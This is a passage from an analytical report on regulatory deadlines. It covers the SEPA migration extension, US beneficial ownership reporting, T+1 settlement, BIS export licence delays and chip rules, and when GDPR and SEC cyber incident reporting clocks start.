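It is much less clear whether companies delayed because they expected the deadline to move. The ECB blamed banks for part of the delay. In some of the larger direct debit markets, banks were not going to finish their products until the last quarter of 2013, so large billers and small companies adopted a "wait-and-see" approach. Small companies also struggled to find software, because the big suppliers' products were too expensive or unsuitable and many smaller suppliers had nothing that met the new standard. These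 companies were waiting for tools they needed, which is similar to waiting for guidance.

Some late companies did not have that excuse. Several large users of direct debits had told the authorities that they planned to switch close to the end date. The ECB thought this was hard to justify because direct debits needed the most preparation.

The Commission argued for relief because keeping the deadline would have hurt people other than the late companies. From 1 February, banks would have had to refuse payments in the old formats even though their systems could still process them. About one in five direct debits was still in an old format that month, so rent, insurance and phone payments would have failed because the companies collecting them had not switched in time, though some billers would surely have found a stopgap under that pressure.

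Parliament and the Council adopted the extension late, on 26 February, published it on 20 March, and backdated it to 31 January. For about seven weeks, banks that handled old-format payments were relying on a law that was not yet in force.

Companies kept switching to the new format after they heard about the extension. Between December and February, the share of direct debits in that format nearly doubled. In Spain it rose from 15% in January to 49% in February, and in Germany from 29% to 53%, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2017). Slovakia went from almost nothing to 100%. Twenty-three days was probably too short for a company to cancel a switch it had already booked with its bank. The February share might have been higher without the extension, but we can't tell from the data because every euro country got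 the extension at the same time.

By August nearly every country reported between 98% and 100%. The regulation had called the six-month extension "one-off", and the EU did not extend the main deadline again, though some countries used options to keep minor exceptions until 2016.

EU countries outside the euro had until 31 October 2016 to adopt the same formats, and they had seen the euro area get extra time. If that had taught them to wait, they should have been later than the euro countries were. Bulgaria's share of credit transfers in the new format rose from 59% in late 2015 to 64% in September 2016, then reached 100% by December. Romania's stayed around 45% until mid-2016, and four Romanian institutions were still only partly compliant at the end of the year. But Denmark and the United Kingdom had been at 100% since 2015. Bulgaria's late jump looks much like Spain's, and Spanish companies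 had no earlier SEPA extension to learn from, so firms leave this kind of work to the end with or without a precedent.

### Ownership reports that the government will delete

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small US companies to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, who owned or controlled them. It aimed to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies. The reporting rule took effect on 1 January 2024. Existing companies had until 1 January 2025 to report, and those formed during 2024 had 90 days.

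FinCEN expected reports from about 32.6 million companies, and the count rose slowly.

| When | Reports filed | Share of 32.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 2.7 million | 8% |
| November 2024 | 6.5 million | 20% |
| Early December 2024 | about 10 million | about 30% |
| End of 2025 | over 16 million | about half |

eMinutes' *All reporting companies are required to report their BOI to FinCEN* attributes the July figure to a congressman. The Tax Adviser's *BOI update* (2024) attributes the November figure to a FinCEN official. NBC San Diego reported the 30% for early December, which came from the office of French Hill, a congressman who wanted to repeal the act. The last figure is from the Treasury inspector general's *Beneficial Ownership Information Report* (2026). These are counts of reports and may include corrections, so the share of companies that filed was probably lower.

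Reports were arriving at about a million a week in early December. At that pace, about 14 million, or 43% of the total, would have arrived by the deadline, and the rest by about mid-May.

On 3 December a federal court in Texas blocked the law nationwide. The Supreme Court lifted that order on 23 January 2025, but another order from the same district kept the deadline on hold until 18 February. FinCEN then set a new date of 21 March. On 2 March the Treasury said it would not enforce the law against American companies, and on 26 March FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) exempted them. In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent and announced it would delete the information Americans had already filed.

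Waiting saved companies money, because the cost of compliance fell entirely on those that filed. FinCEN had estimated that first-year costs would be about $22.7 billion and that companies had already incurred about 40% of that, or roughly $9 billion. Both figures are calculated labour costs, and nobody measured what companies actually spent.

Under the formula, a small company could reasonably have waited. FinCEN estimated that a simple report would take 90 minutes and cost about $82. Rushing a job that short costs almost nothing extra, and officials said they would pursue only wilful offenders. If an honest owner put the expected cost of being late at $8, waiting made sense if the chance of repeal was at least about 9% ($8 ÷ ($82 + $8)). That chance was plausible in the autumn of 2024, when a court in Alabama had already blocked enforcement against one group of plaintiffs and some members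 of Congress wanted to delay or repeal the law.

Few companies seem to have reasoned this way. Wolters Kluwer (2024), which sells filing services, polled 4,427 businesses at a webinar in November and asked why they had not filed. Some 37% were waiting until closer to the end of the year, 32% were unsure whether they needed to file, 12% lacked the resources and 9% thought the law did not apply to them. The company reported in its headline that more than half were waiting for the year's end, but that is true only if those who were unsure are counted as waiting. Repeal was not among the reasons given. Because the respondents were attending a webinar about the law, ignorance of it was presumably a bigger cause among companies at large.

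The early filers followed the same pattern. The FinCEN official said reports were tracking new businesses, which had only 90 days to file. Companies with a whole year mostly waited until the end of the year.

Confusion was understandable. FinCEN opened its filing system on the day the rule took effect and revised its published answers 15 times, bringing the total to more than 120. By the end of 2025 its contact centre had opened more than 355,000 enquiries. The centre would explain the rules but would not tell a particular company whether it had to file. Treasury OIG also recorded 13 apparently fraudulent demands for information or money. Twelve seemed to come from one scheme that used official-looking forms or posed as a government body, so an owner who threw away an unexpected letter about ownership reports may have been right to do so.

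On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. If they win, the reporting duty could return, and companies whose 2024 reports FinCEN has already deleted may have to file again.

### A date that held

On 28 May 2024 the United States halved the time between a share trade and the exchange of shares for money, from two business days to one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had adopted the rule 15 months earlier. It had first proposed March 2024, and industry groups had asked for September. The SEC chose May as a compromise, and the date did not change after that.

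The switch went smoothly. Institutional investors and their brokers have to confirm the details of each trade the same evening, and the share confirmed in time rose from about 73% in January to about 95% just after the change. Settlement failures stayed at around 2%.

Readiness in January was no better than it was for SEPA credit transfers a month before their deadline, so a higher starting point does not explain the difference. The consequences of being late probably mattered more. The clearing house switched everybody on the same day, so a broker could not keep settling in two days while it finished its project. An unprepared broker's own trades would fail that week, and it would have to find the cash or the shares. With SEPA the old formats still worked, so the government could keep them running for latecomers, and everyone knew that it could.

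Firms also had almost no hope of repeal. The industry's main trade bodies had published their own plan for one-day settlement in 2021, and the previous cut, from three days to two, had taken place on schedule in 2017. Firms could test their systems against the clearing house's from August 2023, nine months before the switch, whereas some SEPA users got their banks' final products only weeks before their deadline. The requirement was also simple to state, so firms needed little guidance on what to build. All of these factors favored meeting the deadline, so it is impossible to tell from a single case which mattered most.

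### Whether relief teaches firms to wait

Regulators who grant relief usually say that punishing late firms would hurt other people. That was clearly true of SEPA. For the margin rules, the Basel Committee's *Margin requirements for non-centrally cleared derivatives* (2020) argued that more time would give firms "additional operational capacity". This was reasonable, since the pandemic had just sent their staff home.

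The objection to relief is that it punishes firms that prepared. A company that paid a premium to switch to SEPA by 1 February 2014 paid it for nothing, and both it and other firms will remember that when the next deadline comes. Suppose a firm thinks a regulator is equally likely to be strict, moving one date in ten, or lenient, moving eight in ten. Before it has seen the regulator act, the firm should expect a 45% chance that a date will move. After one postponement, it should raise its estimate for the next date to 72%. If the first date holds, it should lower its estimate to 23%. On the earlier figures, a 72% chance justifies waiting for a firm with only 5 to lose, but not for a firm with 50 to lose. A company that has watched the EU postpone SEPA, MiFID II and now the AI Act's high-risk rules has some reason to wait.

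If extensions bred delay strongly, regulators who gave one should soon have found themselves needing another.

| Reform | Date that moved | Relief announced | Notice | What happened to the new date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEPA | 1 Feb 2014 | 9 Jan 2014 | 23 days | Held |
| LEI | 3 Jan 2018 | 20 Dec 2017 | 14 days | Held |
| Margin, firms above €8 billion | 1 Sept 2020 | July 2019 | 13 months | Moved once more, then held |
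| US ownership reports | 1 Jan 2025 | 3 Dec 2024, by a court | 29 days | Replaced by an exemption |

The two short extensions, for SEPA and identifiers, were enough. The margin rules needed another, but the pandemic explains that better than bad habits do. The clearest counterexample is the Sarbanes-Oxley audit, which the SEC kept postponing for small companies until Dodd-Frank exempted them. A small company that started preparing after each announcement would have wasted its money. But the postponements may not have caused the exemption. Small companies complained about the cost from the beginning, and those complaints could have led to both.

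Four or five cases can't show whether postponements lead firms to wait, and they are not a random sample, since deadlines that move attract more attention than deadlines that hold. A better test would compare when firms began preparing. If postponements do lead firms to wait, firms that have been through one should start later on the next rule than similar firms that haven't. A slowdown in preparation right after a postponement would also count against postponing, provided a comparable group had to keep to the original date. SEPA has monthly figures but no such group, and the surveys before the GDPR did not ask when firms started preparing.

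The GDPR offers a rough test of whether past postponements teach organizations to wait. By 2018, banks and insurers had more experience of moving deadlines than any other industry, including those for SEPA, MiFID II and the first margin requirements. Yet they were the best prepared sector in both the British government's survey and Ponemon's. Their compliance departments probably account for that, and they might have been even better prepared without the history of postponements. But if postponements had taught them to wait, that had less effect than having staff whose job is to read new rules.

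The design of the relief may matter more than whether regulators grant it. ESMA's relief covered only clients that had handed over their papers, while the SEPA extension covered every late company, including those that had not begun. Regulators could have helped late companies without rewarding inaction by asking for proof of progress, such as a booked test with a bank. But that takes time to arrange, and the Commission proposed the extension 23 days before the deadline.

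## Waiting for an export licence

The companies that hoped SEPA or the ownership reports would be delayed could choose when to start. An exporter can file early, make no mistakes and still miss its promised delivery date because it must wait for a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

BIS took 38 days on average to process an application in fiscal year 2023 and 62 days in calendar year 2025. Exporters of chips and chipmaking tools report much longer waits, often more than six months. Exporters did not need to file some of the applications in the queue. BIS has also changed some chip rules with a few days' notice, far less time than it takes to process an application.

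### The steps and their time limits

An exporter first classifies its product by matching it to a code on Commerce's control list. If it is unsure of the code, it can ask BIS, which has 14 days to answer. The code, destination, customer and intended use together determine whether the export needs a licence. If it does and no licence exception applies, the exporter files an application online. BIS estimates that the form takes about 30 minutes.

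BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the export regulations on licensing, sets a time limit for each later step.

| Step | What happens | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial review | BIS approves the application, signals a denial, returns it or refers it to other agencies | 9 | 9 |
| Referral | The Defense, Energy and State departments recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
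| Operating Committee | The chair settles any disagreement between agencies | 14 | 53 |
| Objection | An agency may take the case higher | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Members vote | 11 | 69 |
| Objection | An agency may take the case higher | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Members vote | 11 | 85 |
| Objection | An agency may appeal to the president | 5 | 90 |

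The overall limit of 90 days leaves just enough time for a dispute that reaches the president. When the agencies agree, they should need little more than 39 days, close to the 2023 average.

The 90 days begin when BIS registers the application, not when the exporter sends it. If the application has a serious gap that BIS cannot resolve with the exporter, BIS returns it, and a corrected version starts a new 90-day period.

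An agency that gives no reasoned recommendation within its 30 days counts as having no objection. This default does not apply to BIS, so an exporter does not automatically get a licence when BIS takes more than 90 days.

If BIS intends to deny a licence, the exporter has 20 days to respond to the notice. Unless BIS tells it otherwise, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice, and the exporter then has 45 days to appeal.

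### What stops the clock

Some delays do not count towards the 90 days. The clock stops while BIS waits for an exporter to answer a question or accept a condition, and it can stop while the two sides negotiate after a notice of denial. It also stops while US officials check a foreign customer, seek assurances from another government or consult one under an agreement. For certain sensitive exports to Iran, North Korea and Syria, BIS must give Congress 30 days' notice, and those days do not count either.

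Pre-licence checks on customers explain little of the waiting. BIS made only 54 in fiscal 2025, or about one for every 565 applications it processed in calendar 2025. Questions to exporters probably stop the clock more often, and they cause one of the few delays a firm can shorten, by replying quickly.

An internal BIS policy review is not on the list. Yet in February 2025 licensing officers put some applications on "hold" while the bureau's new acting head reviewed licences, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). The SIA said the officers knew the legal time limits. Lawyers and advisers said that BIS staff could not tell companies when the pause would end.

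### How long the queue is

In a steady queue, the number of applications waiting equals the number that arrive each day times the average wait. If 100 arrive each day, 3,800 are pending when the average wait is 38 days, and 6,200 when it is 62 days.

The real increase was smaller, because BIS also processed fewer applications. It handled nearly 38,000 in fiscal 2023, or about 104 a day, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. In 2025 it handled about 30,500, or 84 a day, a drop of about a fifth. The same formula gives roughly 4,000 pending applications in 2023 and 5,200 in 2025, an increase of about 30%.

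Those figures assume that BIS decides as many applications as it receives. If it sets some aside, the average processing time can stay low while a backlog grows. Suppose 100 applications arrive each day, and BIS decides 95 of them in 40 days and holds the other five indefinitely. After a year it has about 1,800 applications on hold, but the average for decided cases is still 40 days. Even if BIS then decided all of those at once, the average for the year's applications would rise only to about 47 days.

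Most of the slowdown came before 2025. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* gives an average of 60 days for 2024, the last full year of the Biden administration, and 62 for 2025, when a government shutdown interrupted work for 43 days. Staffing is one likely cause. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that the part of BIS that reviews licences had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. Over that period, its work grew with new controls on Russia and China and the transfer of many firearms exports from the State Department. The bureau's budget roughly doubled, but nearly all the new positions went to enforcement and to an office that deals with foreign technology in US supply chains. BIS had not made a long-term staffing plan since 2016.

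The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) also lists staff turnover and the shutdown as causes of slower licensing since January 2025. These cannot explain the rise in 2024, but they may explain why the average did not come back down.

### What exporters say they wait

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed US technology exporters between January and March 2026. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reports that 56% had average review times above 180 days, and 33% had averages of 300 days or more. Only 22% said their average was within the legal limit, and 54% said they had lost business or contracts because of licensing delays.

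These are far longer waits than the official average. The figures below cover increasingly difficult groups of exports.

| Source | What it covers | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | All applications processed in 2025 | 62 days, average |
| Transport Topics on SIA data | Chip licences for allies such as Japan and Canada, first half of 2025 | 76 days, average |
| CSIS | Seven firms for which China was not a primary market | 135 days, median |
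| CSIS | 20 firms for which China was a primary market | 210 days, median |

Much of the gap probably comes from the mix of exports. Two thirds of the CSIS respondents were in the semiconductor industry, and China was a primary market for 77%. BIS's average also includes products and destinations that raise few concerns. If a tenth of all applications took 210 days and the rest took 46, the average would be 62, so both sets of figures can be right.

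CSIS also asked each firm for its own average, so a company that files five applications a year counts as much as one that files 500. BIS's figure covers only applications it has processed, not those still on hold. Firms may include those in their estimates and are unlikely to subtract the days when the clock was stopped.

CSIS acknowledges the survey's weaknesses. The survey had only 31 substantive responses, which came through three trade associations whose members want faster licensing, and firms with bad experiences had more reason to reply. Nobody could verify the answers. The percentages on waiting times fit 27 responses, so 56% is probably 15 firms, and even a random sample of 27 would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

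A July 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, also had 31 respondents. Zheng reports in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* that 66% had licences pending for at least three months and 31% for one to two years. Of the respondents, 56% said comparable licences had taken one to three months before the current administration. That fits the official average of 60 days for 2024, but that average barely changed in 2025, so the extra delay must have fallen mainly on exports like theirs.

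This survey has the same weaknesses as the CSIS one, and some firms may have answered both. It also measures something different, because the 66% would include a company with 50 quick licences and one slow one. Some questions got answers from only about 20 firms. Of the companies facing delays, 73% said they had lost sales to Chinese competitors.

Nearly all the CSIS respondents had more than 500 employees and full-time export compliance staff, and 77% had more than ten years' experience with BIS. These advantages, which small firms facing the GDPR lacked, did not prevent long waits. Several firms got some information about where their applications stood by hiring lawyers with personal connections to BIS officials.

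### Planning for the slow cases

Suppose a toolmaker promises to deliver a machine 150 days after signing the contract and needs 70 days to build and ship it once it has the licence. If it applies the day it signs, it can wait up to 80 days for the licence and still deliver on time. A 38-day review leaves 42 days to spare and a 62-day review leaves 18, but a 210-day review makes the machine 130 days late.

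The toolmaker could build while it waits, but it might never be allowed to ship the machine. In the CSIS survey, 42% of firms had paid to hold inventory because of delays and 12% had paid late penalties. The toolmaker could also apply before it has an order, since BIS does not generally ask for one. But a licence covers a named customer and a set quantity, so the firm would have to guess both. Applications for sales that never happen also lengthen the queue for everyone, as surplus requests for tariff relief did at Commerce.

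The average is a poor guide to when an answer will come. In the mix where nine applications in ten take 46 days and one in ten takes 210, the average is 62 days. A firm that promises its customers an answer within that time will be right nine times out of ten. But if 62 days pass without an answer, the firm has one of the slow cases and should expect to wait about another 148 days.

Licensing delays are a bigger problem when a project depends on several licences. A chip factory that needs ten machines from ten American suppliers cannot start production until the last machine arrives. If each licence independently has a 90% chance of being quick, the chance that all ten are quick is 35%. In practice, the US Bureau of Industry and Security would probably treat applications for the same factory alike, which makes it more likely that all ten are quick, but also that all ten are slow.

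A firm would do better to base its plans on its own past applications for similar products and destinations, allowing enough time to cover nine out of ten of them. In the CSIS survey, 85% of firms took licensing delays into account when planning sales, and 20% were restructuring their business to avoid products under certain control codes. Several had stopped pursuing some sales altogether.

That loses them customers to foreign competitors, which 88% said made comparable products. Respondents who knew about licensing in allied countries said most of those governments took 60 days or fewer. BIS's average for all exports is about the same, so these firms are complaining about the cases that take much longer.

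### Permissions that exporters leave unused

Some exporters could avoid waiting for a licence by using the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a licence exception that BIS created in 2011 for many exports to close allies. The foreign buyer has to certify that it won't re-export the item outside a list of approved countries. An exporter that meets the conditions can ship the same day, whereas the average wait for a licence in 2023 was about 40 days, according to BIS.

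BIS expected exporters to use License Exception STA in almost every case where it was available, but BIS's *Proposed Enhancements and Simplification of License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)* (2023) calls it "persistently underutilized". In fiscal 2022, 10% of the licence applications BIS reviewed were for exports that already qualified for STA. For military items on Commerce's list, the share was 26%.

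These percentages measure how much of BIS's work was unnecessary. They are not take-up rates, because they leave out the exporters that used STA and so never applied. If 4,000 applications came from 10,000 qualifying transactions, take-up was 60%, but if they came from 40,000, it was 90%.

BIS identified several reasons why a firm might still prefer a licence:

- An exporter had to check for exclusions in two places, the STA rule itself and special notes attached to 142 product codes.
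- For military items, every party to the sale must already have appeared on an approved US licence. A new customer therefore needs a licence first, and after getting it the exporter may see little reason to switch.
- Goods shipped under STA could not later move between countries under another common exception. Some buyers with sites in several countries therefore asked their suppliers to get licences.

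Exporters also have to send notices and keep records under STA, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Proposes to Ease Licensing Requirements for Strategic Trade Authorization*. Perhaps more important, a firm that uses the exception decides for itself that it qualifies, and if it is wrong, it has exported without permission. A cautious compliance officer may prefer to wait 40 days and have BIS make that decision.

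BIS proposed simplifying License Exception STA in December 2023. Export Compliance Daily's *New Restrictions on License Exception STA Could Disrupt Supply Chains, Exporters Say* (2024) reports that companies supported wider use of the exception, but the same proposal would have withdrawn it from some sensitive technologies.

Wider use of STA would shorten the queue, though it could raise the official average processing time. If a tenth of applications were eligible and took 20 days each, and the overall average was 38 days, removing them would raise the average to 40.

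Under the Validated End-User (VEU) programme, BIS approves the buyer instead of each sale, so any US supplier may send that buyer certain items without a licence. BIS opened the programme for China in 2007. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) found that only one of the three Chinese companies authorized to receive chipmaking equipment and materials had received any, and that about 6% of US exports of chipmaking equipment to China had gone through the programme.

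The 6% understates how much suppliers used the programme, because most Chinese buyers were not in it. The first five companies BIS approved had accounted for 18% of the value of all licensed trade with China in 2006. If their share of chipmaking equipment was similar, suppliers used the programme for about a third of the sales it could have covered.

The companies gave fairly ordinary reasons. One was still updating its administrative systems and planned to switch from its existing licence that autumn. Another blamed a slump in the industry. A third said some suppliers were using the licences they already had, because Commerce had begun asking for an extra statement from the Chinese government. The regulation did not require that statement, but Commerce wanted it because it had no agreement with China on inspecting the approved sites.

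The programme grew slowly. BIS approved its sixth Chinese company in April 2009, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Revives VEU Export Program for China and India*, and Indian companies had shown so little interest that Commerce promised to promote the programme to them. In 2024 BIS was still looking for ways to expand it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Looking to Increase Use of Validated End-User Program, Official Says* (2024).

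In September 2025 BIS revoked authorizations that had let Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories in China receive American equipment without licences. BIS called the arrangement a "loophole". Suppliers that had avoided the licensing queue for years now had to join it. A firm thinking of using a similar programme would have to consider how long it might last.

### Rules that change faster than BIS answers

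Export controls can change with almost no warning, because the law exempts them from the usual requirements to publish a proposal, take comments and delay the effective date. Three recent chip rules gave exporters very different amounts of time to prepare.

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 to create a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and to control the export of some AI models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. On 13 May, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Exporters that had spent four months preparing lost much of that work, while any that had bet on repeal, as some firms do with financial rules, avoided the loss.

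BIS did not formally rescind the rule for another 18 months. Until then, it was unclear whether the parts that repeated older guidance still held, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). When BIS finally removed most of the text, it kept one licence exception and the worldwide reach of its controls on certain foreign-made chips, so a firm that had discarded all its preparations in May 2025 would have lost some it still needed.

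BIS published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025 with immediate effect, so exporters had no time to prepare. The rule extended the restrictions on blacklisted foreign companies to any business they own at least half of, which meant exporters had to investigate who owned their customers. After 41 days, BIS suspended the rule for one year as part of a trade truce with China.

The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. Four days earlier, BIS filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which extends it to 10 January 2027. Digitimes' *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presents the extension as more time for the truce. In the US-China Business Council's survey, 85% of companies had said that bringing the rule back would affect them moderately or severely.

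The extension lasts 62 days, the average time BIS took to process a licence in 2025. But an exporter can't use it to get a licence in advance, because BIS returns applications for exports that don't currently need one. The exporter can check now who owns its customers, but if the rule returns in January, it will have to stop some shipments and apply for licences that day.

Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced American chips have been able to rent computing power from data centres in other countries. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop such arrangements from circumventing the limits on shipping chips. The newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires a licence to send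 advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned and the exporter meets reporting requirements.

BIS released the rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Shipments already on their way have 30 days of conditional protection. The public can comment until 19 January, two months after the rule took effect.

Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Even if BIS kept to its own 90-day limit for decisions and never stopped the clock, an operator would have had to apply on the first day to be sure of an answer in time. At the 210-day median that CSIS found among exporters to China, an application from 19 November would get an answer in mid-June. BIS may give these cases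 priority, but a careful operator should prepare to cut back its Chinese customers' access in February.

BIS has a reasonable case for giving short notice. If it announced a chip restriction three months ahead, buyers would order as much as they could before the restriction began. That argument is weaker for data centres that already have their chips, which may be why BIS gave them 90 days.

### Whether slow review makes exports safer

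The main argument for taking time over applications is security, because a machine that reaches a weapons programme is very hard to get back, while a wrongly delayed sale costs the exporter money. BIS says that the Biden administration was "rubber-stamping" applications and granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on its blacklist, the Entity List, mostly for the Chinese firms SMIC and Huawei. Between April and December 2025, BIS granted 16 new ones.

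Those numbers show a stricter policy, but BIS can be strict without being slow. If it has decided not to allow a sale, it can refuse within 90 days, and the exporter can then appeal or find another customer. Long reviews make exports safer only if officials use the time to learn something. Putting an application on hold does not fix the problem GAO found in 2025, that reviewers in other departments lacked ready access to all the relevant information because it sat in several separate systems.

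Delay also protects little if the customer can buy the same thing elsewhere. In the US-China Business Council's survey, 82% of companies said their pending licences covered items with comparable non-American alternatives. These companies have an interest in saying so, and a foreign product may be worse than a seller claims, but BIS could test the claim product by product.

Some critics think BIS is both too slow and too lax. In a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained about licensing delays, but also that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025 and had suspended the Affiliates Rule. CSIS accepts that sensitive exports need rigorous review and asks BIS to tell applicants when a policy hold is in effect and roughly how long it will last.

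In April 2026, Representatives Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, introduced the *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026*. Under the bill, Commerce "should" decide applications within 90 days of submission, which is weaker wording than in the existing regulation. The bill is firmer about information, and would require BIS to tell applicants the reason if it has not decided after 120 days.

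BIS would also have to report to Congress every quarter on how many applications were on hold and how many had been pending for 90 days or more, with reasons. It would have to give the median and average wait by country and product code. An exporter of chipmaking tools to China could see the usual wait for its kind of licence, provided Congress published the reports. The bill would not make approval of late applications automatic, so an exporter still waiting on day 120 would get only an explanation.

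## Reporting deadlines that start with an incident

A firm that has suffered a cyberattack sets much of its own reporting timetable, unlike an exporter waiting for BIS to decide on a licence application. The reporting period starts only when the firm notices the attack or, under some rules, decides how serious it is. A firm that is slow to do both can report months after the attack and still meet its deadline.

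### Six stages between an attack and a report

The reporting process starts with an event, such as an attacker copying a customer database. A monitoring tool, an employee or an outsider then detects something odd, and someone has to escalate it to a person with the authority to act. The firm classifies the incident by working out what the attacker took, how serious the loss is and which reporting rules apply. Lawyers review what the firm must disclose and to whom, and someone files the report.

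Lawmakers have set reporting deadlines to start at different stages of an incident. The Cyber Resilience Act in the table is the EU's law on the security of hardware and software products.

| Rule | What starts the clock | First report due | Later reports | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Becoming aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours | Missing details, in phases | Data protection authority |
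| SEC, Item 1.05 | Deciding that a cyber incident is material | Four business days | An amendment within four business days of new information | The public |
| NIS2 | Becoming aware of a significant incident | 24 hours | At 72 hours, then a final report a month later | National authority |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Becoming aware of a severe incident, or of attackers exploiting a flaw in a product | 24 hours | At 72 hours, then a final report | National response teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |

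When a reporting deadline starts with an incident, the regulator usually learns the starting time from the firm, in the same report that it has to check for lateness. When a rule applies from a fixed date, the regulator already knows when every firm's time ran out.

Under the GDPR, a firm is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. It may investigate briefly first, and the 72-hour notification period doesn't run during that time. The investigation has no fixed time limit, but an authority can treat a firm that delays as having failed to notify. A firm that loses an unencrypted USB stick is aware when it realizes the stick is gone. If a supplier holds the data, the 72 hours normally start when the supplier tells the firm about the breach. The supplier must do that "without undue delay" but has no set deadline, so if a payroll company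 takes two weeks to tell its client, the client's deadline normally moves back by two weeks.

It was also unclear whose awareness of a breach starts the 72-hour period. In *Public consultation on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, Rasle (2022) complained that the draft guidelines did not settle whether top management had to be aware or any employee would do. He wrote that staff in some companies held back from telling senior managers because they wrongly believed this kept the 72 hours from starting. This is one person's account, without figures, but the incentive he describes is real.

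Item 1.05 is part of Form 8-K, which US-listed companies use to announce important events between regular reports. It took effect in December 2023. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and the company makes that judgement. The SEC first proposed that companies decide whether an incident is material "as soon as reasonably practicable". After companies objected that this would push them to guess, the SEC changed the wording to "without unreasonable delay".

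The agency gave examples of delay it would consider unreasonable, such as putting off a board committee's meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene, or rewriting the response plan in the middle of an incident to extend the company's own deadlines. If an attacker has taken large quantities of particularly important data, the company may know enough to decide before it knows the full extent of the theft.

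### One breach under two rules

Suppose a company with shares listed in New York holds the records of German customers, and an attacker copies them.

| Date (2026) | What happens | GDPR | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 2 March | The attacker copies the records | – | – |
| Mon 9 March, 10 a.m. | A monitoring tool raises an alert | – | – |
| Tue 10 March, 3 p.m. | The security team confirms the theft | 72 hours start | – |
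| Fri 13 March, 3 p.m. | | Notice due | – |
| Tue 17 March | A committee decides that the theft is material | – | Four business days start |
| Mon 23 March | | – | Form 8-K due |

The company tells the German authority four days after the alert and its investors 14 days after. If the committee does not decide until 14 April, the GDPR deadline stays the same, but the Form 8-K isn't due until 20 April, 42 days after the alert. The company has filed on time in both cases unless the SEC can show that the committee delayed unreasonably, which it probably could here because the company knew on 10 March that its customers' records were gone.

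Slower detection would delay both deadlines. If nobody read the alert until 16 March and everything else took as long as before, both reports would come a week later, and neither would be late.

The SEC's approach also favours companies with slow procedures. The SEC considers following normal internal procedures enough to show good faith, so a company whose procedures have always allowed three weeks for the decision is safer than one that extends a three-day procedure to ten days during a crisis.

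In practice, the GDPR may limit how long such a company can wait. If a breach is likely to put people at high risk, the company must tell them as well as the authority, and a letter to several hundred thousand customers soon reaches journalists. A company with no European customers faces less of this pressure, although US state laws also require notices to the people affected, usually with longer deadlines.

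The SEC lets a company postpone disclosure by up to 30 days if the attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can be extended by up to 30 more days, and then by up to another 60 in extraordinary national security cases. In the example, the full delay would move the latest filing date from 23 March to 21 July, and the SEC could extend it further.

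### How late the reports are

*Lessons Learned* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, reviews the 26 companies that had filed under Item 1.05 by February 2025. The median time from detecting the incident to filing was 4.5 business days and the mean was 7.88, so a few companies took much longer than the rest.

Nearly half of the companies filed within four business days of detecting the incident. They were certainly on time, because the deadline runs from the date a company decides an incident is material, which cannot come before detection. Few companies publish that date, so it is usually unclear whether the others were on time. The filing-data vendor edgar.tools found that only 12 of 71 filings gave the date, and nine of those 12 were on time. The overall on-time rate could therefore be anywhere from 13%, if the other 59 were all late, to 96%, if they were all on time.

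The vendor concluded that compliance "looks strong". That is plausible given Debevoise's figures, but the 12 filings don't establish it, because a company that missed its deadline has a good reason to leave out the date that would show that it was late.

Under the GDPR, a firm that takes longer than 72 hours to report a data breach has to explain the delay in its notice, and the authority can fine it up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The best-known fines for lateness are far smaller. In 2021, the Dutch authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late, in which criminals had tricked hotel staff into giving up login details.

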